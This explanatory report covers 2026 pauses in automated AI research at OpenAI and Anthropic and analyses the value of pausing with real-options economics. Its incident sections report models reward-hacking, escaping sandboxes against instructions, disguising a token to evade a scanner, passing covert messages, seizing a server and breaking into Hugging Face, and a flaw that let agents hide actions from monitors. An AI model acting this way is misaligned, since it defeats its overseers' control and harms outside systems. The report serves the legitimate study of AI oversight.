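# Can an AI company undo a pause in its automated research? Reversibility and the value of waiting

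## What can an AI company pause, and what would undoing it mean?

Automated AI research is research and engineering on new AI models, done largely by existing models. The leading developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rely on it every day. They use agents, which are programs built on their own models that can work through long chains of steps, to write code, launch experiments and read the results. People choose the questions and judge the answers. Under full automation, a model would design and build its own successor without human help. This is called recursive self-improvement, and neither company claims to have reached it.

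Fortune (2026) reports that many safety researchers fear an "intelligence explosion" in which work on keeping models in line with human intentions would fall behind and AI systems would outrun people's ability to control them. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In the summer of 2026, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, then resumed it. An internal pause like this temporarily stops one named activity while other work continues. As an early response to signs of self-accelerating progress, it seems to sacrifice little because the company can restart the activity, whereas a law or treaty is hard to reverse. The strength of that reasoning depends on exactly what the company stops and what it recovers by restarting.

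### How far automated research has gone

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June the agents' total was below the humans'. But agents do very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully over the previous six months. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

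As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity.

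In September, Anthropic added an index of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reaches at least AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, and no measured area reaches AL5.

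OpenAI's 3.1 and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared to tell which company is further along, because each company measures itself by its own method and partly with its own models. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used a Claude model to judge Claude's coding sessions. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own caveats, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, include the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

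Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research. It found that the survey in that case provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), made in November after METR had spent eleven weeks with confidential data and staff. It found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in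 training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

Employees who used the strongest internal model, meanwhile, estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Part of the gap between that estimate and the 1.9 figure is probably real, because one person's output is not the same as a whole laboratory's pace. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so code written faster has to wait for review. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to discount self-reports.

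Even this check depends on the company. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give rivals a roadmap, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

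### What can stop while the rest goes on

An AI company can separately stop training runs, reinforcement learning (RL), evaluations and internal deployment, and it can also hold back a public release. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. RL is training in which a model acts, receives a score and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher; in RL with tools, the model acts by running code or operating other software. Evaluations test what a model can do. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model it built, for example as a research agent, whether or not the public has access.

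| What the company stops | What goes on |
|---|---|
| One training run | Other runs, small experiments, data preparation, all use of finished models |
| RL with tools | Training in which the model does not act, such as learning to predict text; finished models; human research |
| Internal use of a model as a research agent | People's own research, agents built on other models, training runs already under way, customers' use |
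| Evaluations | Training and internal use, about which the company now learns less |
| A public release | Everything inside the company, including research with the unreleased model |

When OpenAI put tighter restrictions on one of its models, Astra, in August 2026, most of the computing power freed from Astra's experiments went to other models. The total computing power used across the RL work that the company analysed hardly changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* points out that restrictions on one model may therefore move research elsewhere without slowing AI development overall.

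Stopping the internal use of research agents would reduce automated research more than any other pause. In OpenAI's August figures, people supplied one of every 4.1 workdays, so about a quarter of the working hours would remain if all agents stopped. The loss of output could be much larger or smaller, because an agent's hour is not worth the same as a person's. It would also reduce safety research. Raj reports that in one sample week in July, about 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research went to safety, compared with about 6% of the compute for its AI research as a whole. If that week was typical, a company that switched off its agents would lose a larger share of its compute for safety research than of its compute for other research.

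Of the pauses available to an AI company, holding back a release does the least to slow its automated research. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic could have withheld every new model from the public all year without slowing its automated research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) also warn that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the company.

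A company may have reason to pause evaluations, even though it uses them to find out whether its worry was justified, because a test can itself do harm. Fist and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that, during a test of its hacking skills, reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment.

### The case for acting early

The claim that a company should pause at an early stage runs as follows:

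1. Signs of self-accelerating progress are ambiguous.
2. A company can undo an internal pause.
3. Governments and the public cannot undo their measures, or can do so only slowly.
4. So a company should act on weaker evidence than a government.

The parts come from different writers, who had different purposes.

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues found limited and conflicting evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. METR's November figure largely settles that question for one company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* how outsiders could miss the change. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend, and the acceleration shows only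 when the unreleased models are plotted too.

It is unclear whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but Fist and colleagues think limited compute or diminishing returns to research might mean that even full automation only keeps the present trend going. It is also unclear when the signs should count as alarming. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

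There is less published support than there appears to be for the claim that a company can undo its pause. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that a cautious developer that wants to restrain itself "can just do it", without others having to slow down too. Anthropic calls a pause by a single lab "achievable immediately". Both remarks are about how easily a pause starts. The clearest evidence that a pause can end is that OpenAI's did. Anthropic also writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic is describing a pause by many labs, but the same applies within one company, because managers who never said what would lift the pause have no agreed point at which to lift it.

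Fist and colleagues imply more than argue that governments find it harder to reverse course. They want policymakers to prefer steps that are worthwhile even if the risk proves small, and to avoid setting up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Misuse is a more pressing worry if the apparatus would outlast the reason for creating it. Anthropic observes that past arms-control regimes took decades to build, but this again concerns starting restraint rather than reversing it. Carlsmith raises a problem more directly relevant to reversal, which is that international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI development. Restraint by a single company does this much less.

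At least one company has acted in line with this conclusion. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra on what it called preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. Hacking is a different danger from self-acceleration, but OpenAI showed the same readiness to act early. For public policy, Fist and colleagues ask for more. They want thresholds based on careful analysis, and a shift of resources away from the risky research once it exceeds a threshold.

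An internal pause that is easy to undo needs less evidence of danger only if it also averts enough harm. Suppose a pause causes harm *C* and, if the danger is real, averts harm *B*. Pausing is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *C*/*B*. An easily undone pause has a small *C*, but its *B* may be small too. To use invented numbers, a government measure that causes harm of 10 and averts 100 is worth taking above a probability of 10%. A company's pause that causes harm of 1 and averts the same 100 is worth taking above 1%, but if it averts only 10, the threshold is 10% again. Anthropic thinks that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, since it would mainly change who is in front.

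### Three senses of "reversible"

How small *C* is depends on what "undo" means. It can mean that the company can restart the work, that it can regain the position it would have had without the pause, or that someone can undo the effects on the world. After a two-week stop of one training run, for example, only the restart is more or less automatic.

Engineers can restart a paused training run from its last saved state, because training software saves the state of the model at intervals. Conditions may have changed in the meantime. OpenAI restored a service that its training depends on with significant new restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to them.

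Pausing a training run for two weeks delays the finished model by about two weeks, along with whatever the company meant to build with it. The company can recover some of that time by giving the run more computers afterwards, but this takes them away from other projects. The faster research is moving, the more progress is lost in each week of a pause. At the pace that METR measured, stopping all of Anthropic's progress for two weeks would lose nearly four weeks of progress at the rate before October 2025, though stopping one run would lose less.

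How much the delay matters depends on the company's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer slows down without actively falling behind, and "dropping out of the race" when it slows down even though it will fall behind. A developer three months ahead can lose two weeks and still be in front, but one that is only a week ahead would fall behind.

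Restarting the run does not undo what rivals did during the two-week pause. If a competitor released a model in that time, its customers have it and other laboratories have begun to learn from it. If a competitor used the time to train a stronger research agent, that agent is now working on the next model. Restarting the run also does not undo anything the company's own models did before the pause.

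## What happened when companies stopped and restarted work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their research in 2026 and restarted most of it within weeks. Many of these pauses followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test.

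The pauses began in roughly this order:

| What stopped | Trigger | What continued | Length | Condition for restart | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments (April) | Faulty environments were outpacing the checks | Not reported | About a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review | Common specification, rebuilt review process |
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model (before July) | The model got round its restrictions | Not reported | Not reported | New safeguards did well on replayed sessions | Retrained model, monitoring of whole sessions |
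| OpenAI: hacking evaluations (about July 5) | Agents had taken over an internal server | Not reported | About two days | Repairs to the server | Known routes of attack closed |
| OpenAI: runs of its top models that could execute code or reach the internet (July 20) | Hugging Face attack | Runs without such tools | Varied; some still stopped on August 26 | Separate clearance for each workload | Stronger isolation, more monitoring |
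| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release (after July 20) | Hugging Face attack | Other research, customer products | Two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring | Stricter security and alignment standards |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run (summer) | Hugging Face attack and worries about Astra | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements | Training under those requirements |
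| Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and, briefly, internal ones (summer) | Claude models had broken into real systems | Not reported | Under six weeks | New rules and safeguards | Tighter isolation, live monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments (summer) | The same break-ins | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks; some still stopped on August 31 | New monitoring or a manual review | Automatic blocking of escape attempts |
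| OpenAI: Astra work below the strictest security standard (August 7) | Signs of critical hacking ability | Astra work that met the standard, other models | Varied; much still stopped on August 18 | Move to a more secure environment | Higher security, monitoring of all tool use |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models (September 20) | A research model reached the internet | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | No internet access in training |

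### Before the Hugging Face attack

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started to reward-hack, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Engineers restored a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the tasks that taught them, and resumed training. Despite the lost training, this is the closest case to a full reversal in the 2026 record, because the damage was confined to the model and the company had an earlier copy.

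In April, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning (RL) environments faster than its systems could vet them. An environment consists of a task, the setting the model works in, and the rule that scores it. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

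Anthropic started a company-wide security drive in the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the engineers' move as news from the end of August, but Anthropic dates it to the spring.

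OpenAI's first reported pause of the year involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong when a few employees used it. The model entered a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat on Slack, but the contest rules called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another session, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

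OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, though one was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. Several weeks before July 20, OpenAI restored limited access to the retrained model under closer monitoring, and it reported no serious evasion afterwards.

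The next restart went badly. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic from a hacking evaluation. Responders found that agents were leaving each other messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages to the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, found that agents had gained administrator control, closed the routes they had used and restarted the evaluations on July 7.

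On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. An internal team had seen the messaging in late May, but the leaders handling the July breach did not realise what it meant. The evaluations were easy to restart, but restarting them brought back the danger, because the repair had fixed a server without changing the agents' readiness to attack servers and share what they learned.

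### OpenAI's summer pauses

On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It disabled the evaluation behind the attack, temporarily shut down the service that runs sandboxes for training, and stopped its top models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then checked each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes. On August 26, work was still, in OpenAI's words, "slowly resuming".

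OpenAI took several days to fully shut down the research model that had led the attack. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work with its model family. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found one more version that was still getting a little traffic and shut that down too. It moved the saved copies into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

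The two-week RL pause applied only to OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. Some RL on Astra also continued during those weeks. OpenAI says that most of the computing power for Astra's RL experiments between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements, which implies that some went to other things.

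The public learned about the pause in stages. In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing down testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended, and did not give exact dates. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini writes. In its September posts, however, OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training systems.

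OpenAI restricted work on Astra from August 7 for a different reason, which was preliminary evidence that the model could find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically for its hacking ability. Work on Astra could continue only in the most secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work there first. By OpenAI's figures, computing power for Astra-class RL fell by 59.2% in the following week, and about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models.

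OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run the longest. On August 18, the company said it was using smaller training runs and evaluations first, to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements, but does not specify how much evidence of alignment was enough. Even if the hold began as early as July 20, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

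Anthropic advises that a pause should specify in advance what will lift it and who decides. OpenAI seems to have worked out some of this during its pause. It defined its new security requirements in the weeks after the attack, and in late August it was still writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Work restarted anyway, but without a condition set in advance, outsiders had little to check the restart against.

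### Anthropic's summer pauses

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to examine its own evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

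Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal hacking evaluations. It gives no dates for either stop, but its investigation started after OpenAI's disclosure and both kinds of evaluation were running again by August 31, so the stops probably lasted less than six weeks.

Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier, a program that checks for attempts to escape the test or signs of unexpected internet access. It responds by blocking the action, ending the task and alerting a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases had led to a break-in elsewhere.

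External partners had to accept new rules. Evaluations now run without internet access by default, and the partner checks this every time. The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, so that people can repair the holes it finds. Partners must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for answers outside the test. Evaluators had previously told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as simulated. Partners must now write instead that the model *should not* use the internet, which remains a clear instruction even if someone has left a connection open.

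Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them, adjusted so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Anthropic restarted this work in stages, so the pause has no single restart date. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

### The September pause

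OpenAI paused again 23 days after restarting its largest run. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The incident shows that the security work of July and August had left at least one way for a model to get online. It is unclear from reports whether this model came from the restarted run, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI restarted the run too soon.

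A wire report carried by NDTV dates the model's access to the internet to September 2, but this is probably a misprint for September 20. In an October post quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI says it resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that the pause came amid several reports of agents going beyond their tasks. Some agents had been collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

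This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. Of all the pauses in 2026, this one came closest to switching off a company's research agents, the step that would slow automated research most. Researchers may still have had agents built on weaker models.

OpenAI kept some agents running to test its defences by trying to break out of the research environments. Teams of these agents exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Agents in environments that should have been isolated from each other also exchanged messages. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, but this doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors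 would detect.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. An attacker could run code on systems that use it by sending them malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

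OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed RL and internal use of its top models on October 1 and announced the restart on October 23. It now bars internet access during the models' training.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published separate findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The review found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The evidence for the repairs made during the September pause is OpenAI's own account.

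### What set the pauses off, and who checked them

Companies stopped work in 2026 because of break-ins, evasions, faulty training tasks and, for Astra, evidence of dangerous hacking skill. None stopped because a measure of research speed had crossed a threshold. The nearest link is OpenAI's August post, which gives "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason better safeguards had become urgent. Companies could respond to all of the
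 triggers with specific repairs and restart when they considered the repairs good enough. A pause over research accelerating too fast might have no comparable repair to wait for, so the short pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about how long such a pause would last.

Almost everything known about the pauses comes from the companies that paused. METR (2026) and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they looked mostly at July 7 to 13, before the main pauses began. At the end of August, Anthropic was still only planning to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. The record probably also omits occasions when staff saw a reason to stop but carried on. The June 27 decision became public only because the same agents later attacked another company.

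## When is it worth paying to wait?

If a company pauses for two weeks and then resumes the same work unchanged, it only delays the danger by two weeks. A pause reduces the danger if the company fixes something in the meantime, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, or if it learns whether it should continue at all. Economists analyze the value of such learning using *real options*. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business or research decision later, when more information is available. *Option value* is the value of keeping that choice open.

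### Where the value comes from

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) imagine a government that plans to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. The canal would permanently ruin the park's ecology, but the government could put off digging and still build it later. So the canal's benefits must exceed its costs, including the loss of the park, by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later.

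Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same kind of choice about developing wild land. They showed that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more about the land's future value will always underestimate the case for leaving it wild (as explained in Fisher and Hanemann, 1986, *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*). Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*, the part of option value that comes from expecting to learn something before making the irreversible choice. Henry (1974) described the same value.

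In these examples, the irreversible step is an action, such as digging or building. Fisher and Hanemann studied a case where the irreversible step is doing nothing. Sewage feeds algae in a lake, and the trout decline. If the authorities control the pollution now and later find that the lake was in no danger, they can let the pollution resume. But if they clean up the water too late, the trout may never return, because another fish has taken their place. Automated AI research is more like the lake than the canal, because it continues unless somebody stops it.

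Companies face the same problem when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investments are largely irreversible and that firms can usually postpone them. Dixit and Pindyck gave the theory a more detailed treatment in 1994. McDonald and Siegel calculated how much difference postponement can make. Suppose a project costs *F* and would be worth *V* if the firm invested today. *V* grows at an average rate *α* and fluctuates with a yearly variance *σ²*, and the interest rate is *r*. The firm should wait until *V* reaches

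*F* × *γ*/(*γ* − 1),

where *γ* is the positive solution of ½*σ²γ*(*γ* − 1) + *αγ* − *r* = 0.

With an interest rate of 2%, a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14% a year) and no average growth, *γ* is 2. The firm should then wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Investing today in a project worth exactly its cost would earn nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), kept the doubling as a main result.

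The value of waiting shrinks if the opportunity loses value over time. If *V* falls by 5% a year on average, the right to invest later is worth only 6.3 cents per dollar, and by the same formula the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.19 times its cost. A rival can also make the project, and therefore the option, worthless.

Waiting has option value only if one choice is harder to undo than the other, information that could change the decision arrives in time, and the decision-maker acts on it. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if a firm could always recover its investment. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly shows that uncertainty has no effect on when a firm should invest in a single large project if it can fully reverse the investment. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the information arrives whatever the authorities decide. That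 may not hold for a company that has to run its models to learn about them.

### The price of a pause, in numbers

Suppose a company receives a warning that its research agents are about to become dangerous, and the warning has an 8% chance of being correct. If the company continues, it gains 100 if the warning is false and loses 1,000 if it is correct. Stopping for good yields 0. These numbers are invented. The expected value of continuing is 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12, so if the company has to decide immediately, continuing is slightly better than stopping. Stopping would be better if the warning had more than a 9.1% chance of being correct.

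The company can also pause, at a cost of 5, and run a test. The test catches 70% of real dangers and wrongly flags 20% of false ones, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Danger is real | Danger is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test raises a flag | 5.6% | 18.4% |
| Test is clean | 2.4% | 73.6% |

More than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, but a flag still raises the chance of danger from 8% to 23%. Continuing would then lose 156.7 on average, so the company should stop. A clean result lowers the chance to about 3%, so the company should continue. The expected value of pausing is 0.736 × 100 − 0.024 × 1,000 − 5 = 44.6, nearly four times that of continuing without a pause.

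A perfect test would make the pause worth 87. A useless test would make it worth 7, because the company would lose 5 by pausing and then go on anyway. With the imperfect test, pausing is better than going on as long as the company loses less than 37.6 by pausing.

That limit of 37.6 is also the quasi-option value, which Fisher and Hanemann define by comparing two planners. Both will use new information if it arrives, but the second assumes when planning that none will. Both value going on now at 12, because the company couldn't turn back whatever it learned later. The first planner values a pause at 44.6 and the second values it at 7, a difference of 37.6. A manager who plans like the second would reject the pause because 7 is less than 12, even though the pause is worth 44.6.

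The value of the test also depends on how likely the company thought the danger was beforehand:

| Chance that the warning is real | Best choice without a test | Value of that choice | Value with a free test | Most the company should pay to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Go on | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 5% | Go on | 45 | 61 | 16 |
| 8% | Go on | 12 | 49.6 | 37.6 |
| 12% | Stop | 0 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 20% | Stop | 0 | 4 | 4 |
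| 25% | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below about 2.8%, the company should go on even after a flag, since most flags would be false. Above about 21%, it should stop even after a clean result. In both cases, it would be waiting for a result that couldn't change its decision. A pause to run this test is most valuable when the company is close to undecided. This limits the advice to pause early, because when a warning is still very weak, a company may have no reason to pause for a test until it has a better one.

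The value of pausing also depends on how much harm the company could undo by stopping late. Suppose the company could continue its research during the test and undo all the harm if the test flagged a problem. It would learn the same thing without giving up 5 to pause, so the quasi-option value would be zero. If a late stop prevented only half the harm, continuing while testing would be worth 21.6, and the company should be willing to give up as much as 28 to pause instead. Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview came close to the fully reversible case, but OpenAI had no comparable way to undo the Hugging Face attack.

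A pause can also be worthwhile without any test if the company uses it for repairs. If repairs cut the probability of danger from 8% to 4%, resuming is worth 56, or 51 after subtracting the loss from pausing. This is slightly more than the imperfect test was worth. The 2026 pauses mostly allowed time for repairs of this kind, and their value depends on whether the repairs worked.

### Why only bad news counts

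Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that an investor should commit only if waiting costs more than the expected loss from committing now, which is the probability that later news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In the example, the test raises a flag 24% of the time, and going on after a flag would lose 156.7 on average, so the expected loss is 37.6, the same figure as before.

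Good news doesn't change how much the company should pay to pause. Suppose the agents would also make a discovery worth 50 in exactly the cases where the test comes out clean. The company would get the discovery whether it went on now or after the pause, so both choices would be worth 38 more, and it should still pay no more than 37.6 to pause. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits Bernanke's 1983 article with formulating this "bad news principle".

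The hope that automated research will bring great benefits is a reason not to pause only to the extent that those benefits would shrink or disappear during the delay. If a pause makes a cure arrive two weeks later, patients lose two weeks of treatment, and only that loss counts against pausing, not the cure's full value.

Bernanke's principle concerns someone who would otherwise commit. In the rows of the table where the company would otherwise stop for good, the pause's value comes from good news, because a clean test result can lead the company to resume work it would have abandoned. At a 12% chance of danger, for example, a company that has to decide at once should give up the work, while one that pauses and tests can resume if the result is clean.

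Bernanke also shows that uncertainty gives investors a reason to wait only if they expect to learn more soon. In his example, an economy imports energy, and its suppliers have just formed a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they can't convert one into the other. Until they find out whether the cartel will last, they may build neither, even though both look better than leaving the money idle. If they expected to learn nothing soon, they would have no reason to wait, because uncertainty that is, in Bernanke's words, "not likely to be shortly reduced does not affect the investment decision".

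The more evidence an investor already has, the less they learn from one more piece. Bernanke compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of black and white marbles, to which each new observation adds one marble. One more marble changes the proportions far more in an urn of five than in an urn of five hundred. This favours pausing soon after a company starts using a new kind of research agent, when a few weeks of observation could change the company's mind, provided the company can make observations during the pause.

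### When the answer changes nothing

The calculations so far assume that the company acts on the test result. If it restarts regardless of the result, the pause is worth 7, even with a perfect test. If it never restarts, even after a clean result, the pause is worth −5, which is 17 less than going on at once. But the company doesn't have to act on every flag. With the imperfect test and a cost of 5, pausing is better than going on as long as managers stop after at least 14% of the flags.

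Adner and Levinthal argued in 2004 that a series of decisions does not always amount to a real option. As Tewari (2026) summarises their argument in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the decision-maker needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. A pause can fail to meet any of these conditions. Managers may have promised investors a release date and so be unable to refuse a restart. The pause may drag on and cost far more than 5. Or the company may restart on a fixed date without looking at the evidence, so that the pause only delays the research.

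Even without such commitments, OpenAI let a hacking evaluation continue after the June alert, and reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings. Both companies had paid for monitoring that worked but failed to act on what it found.

Companies also have a financial reason to ignore a flag if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose the company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss of 1,000. Going on now is then worth 84 to the company, and going on after a flag is still worth something. It would carry on whatever the test showed, so its best choice would be to skip the pause. A flag would change its decision only if it counted at least about a third of the harm as its own, and the pause would be worth its cost of 5 only if that share reached about 42%.

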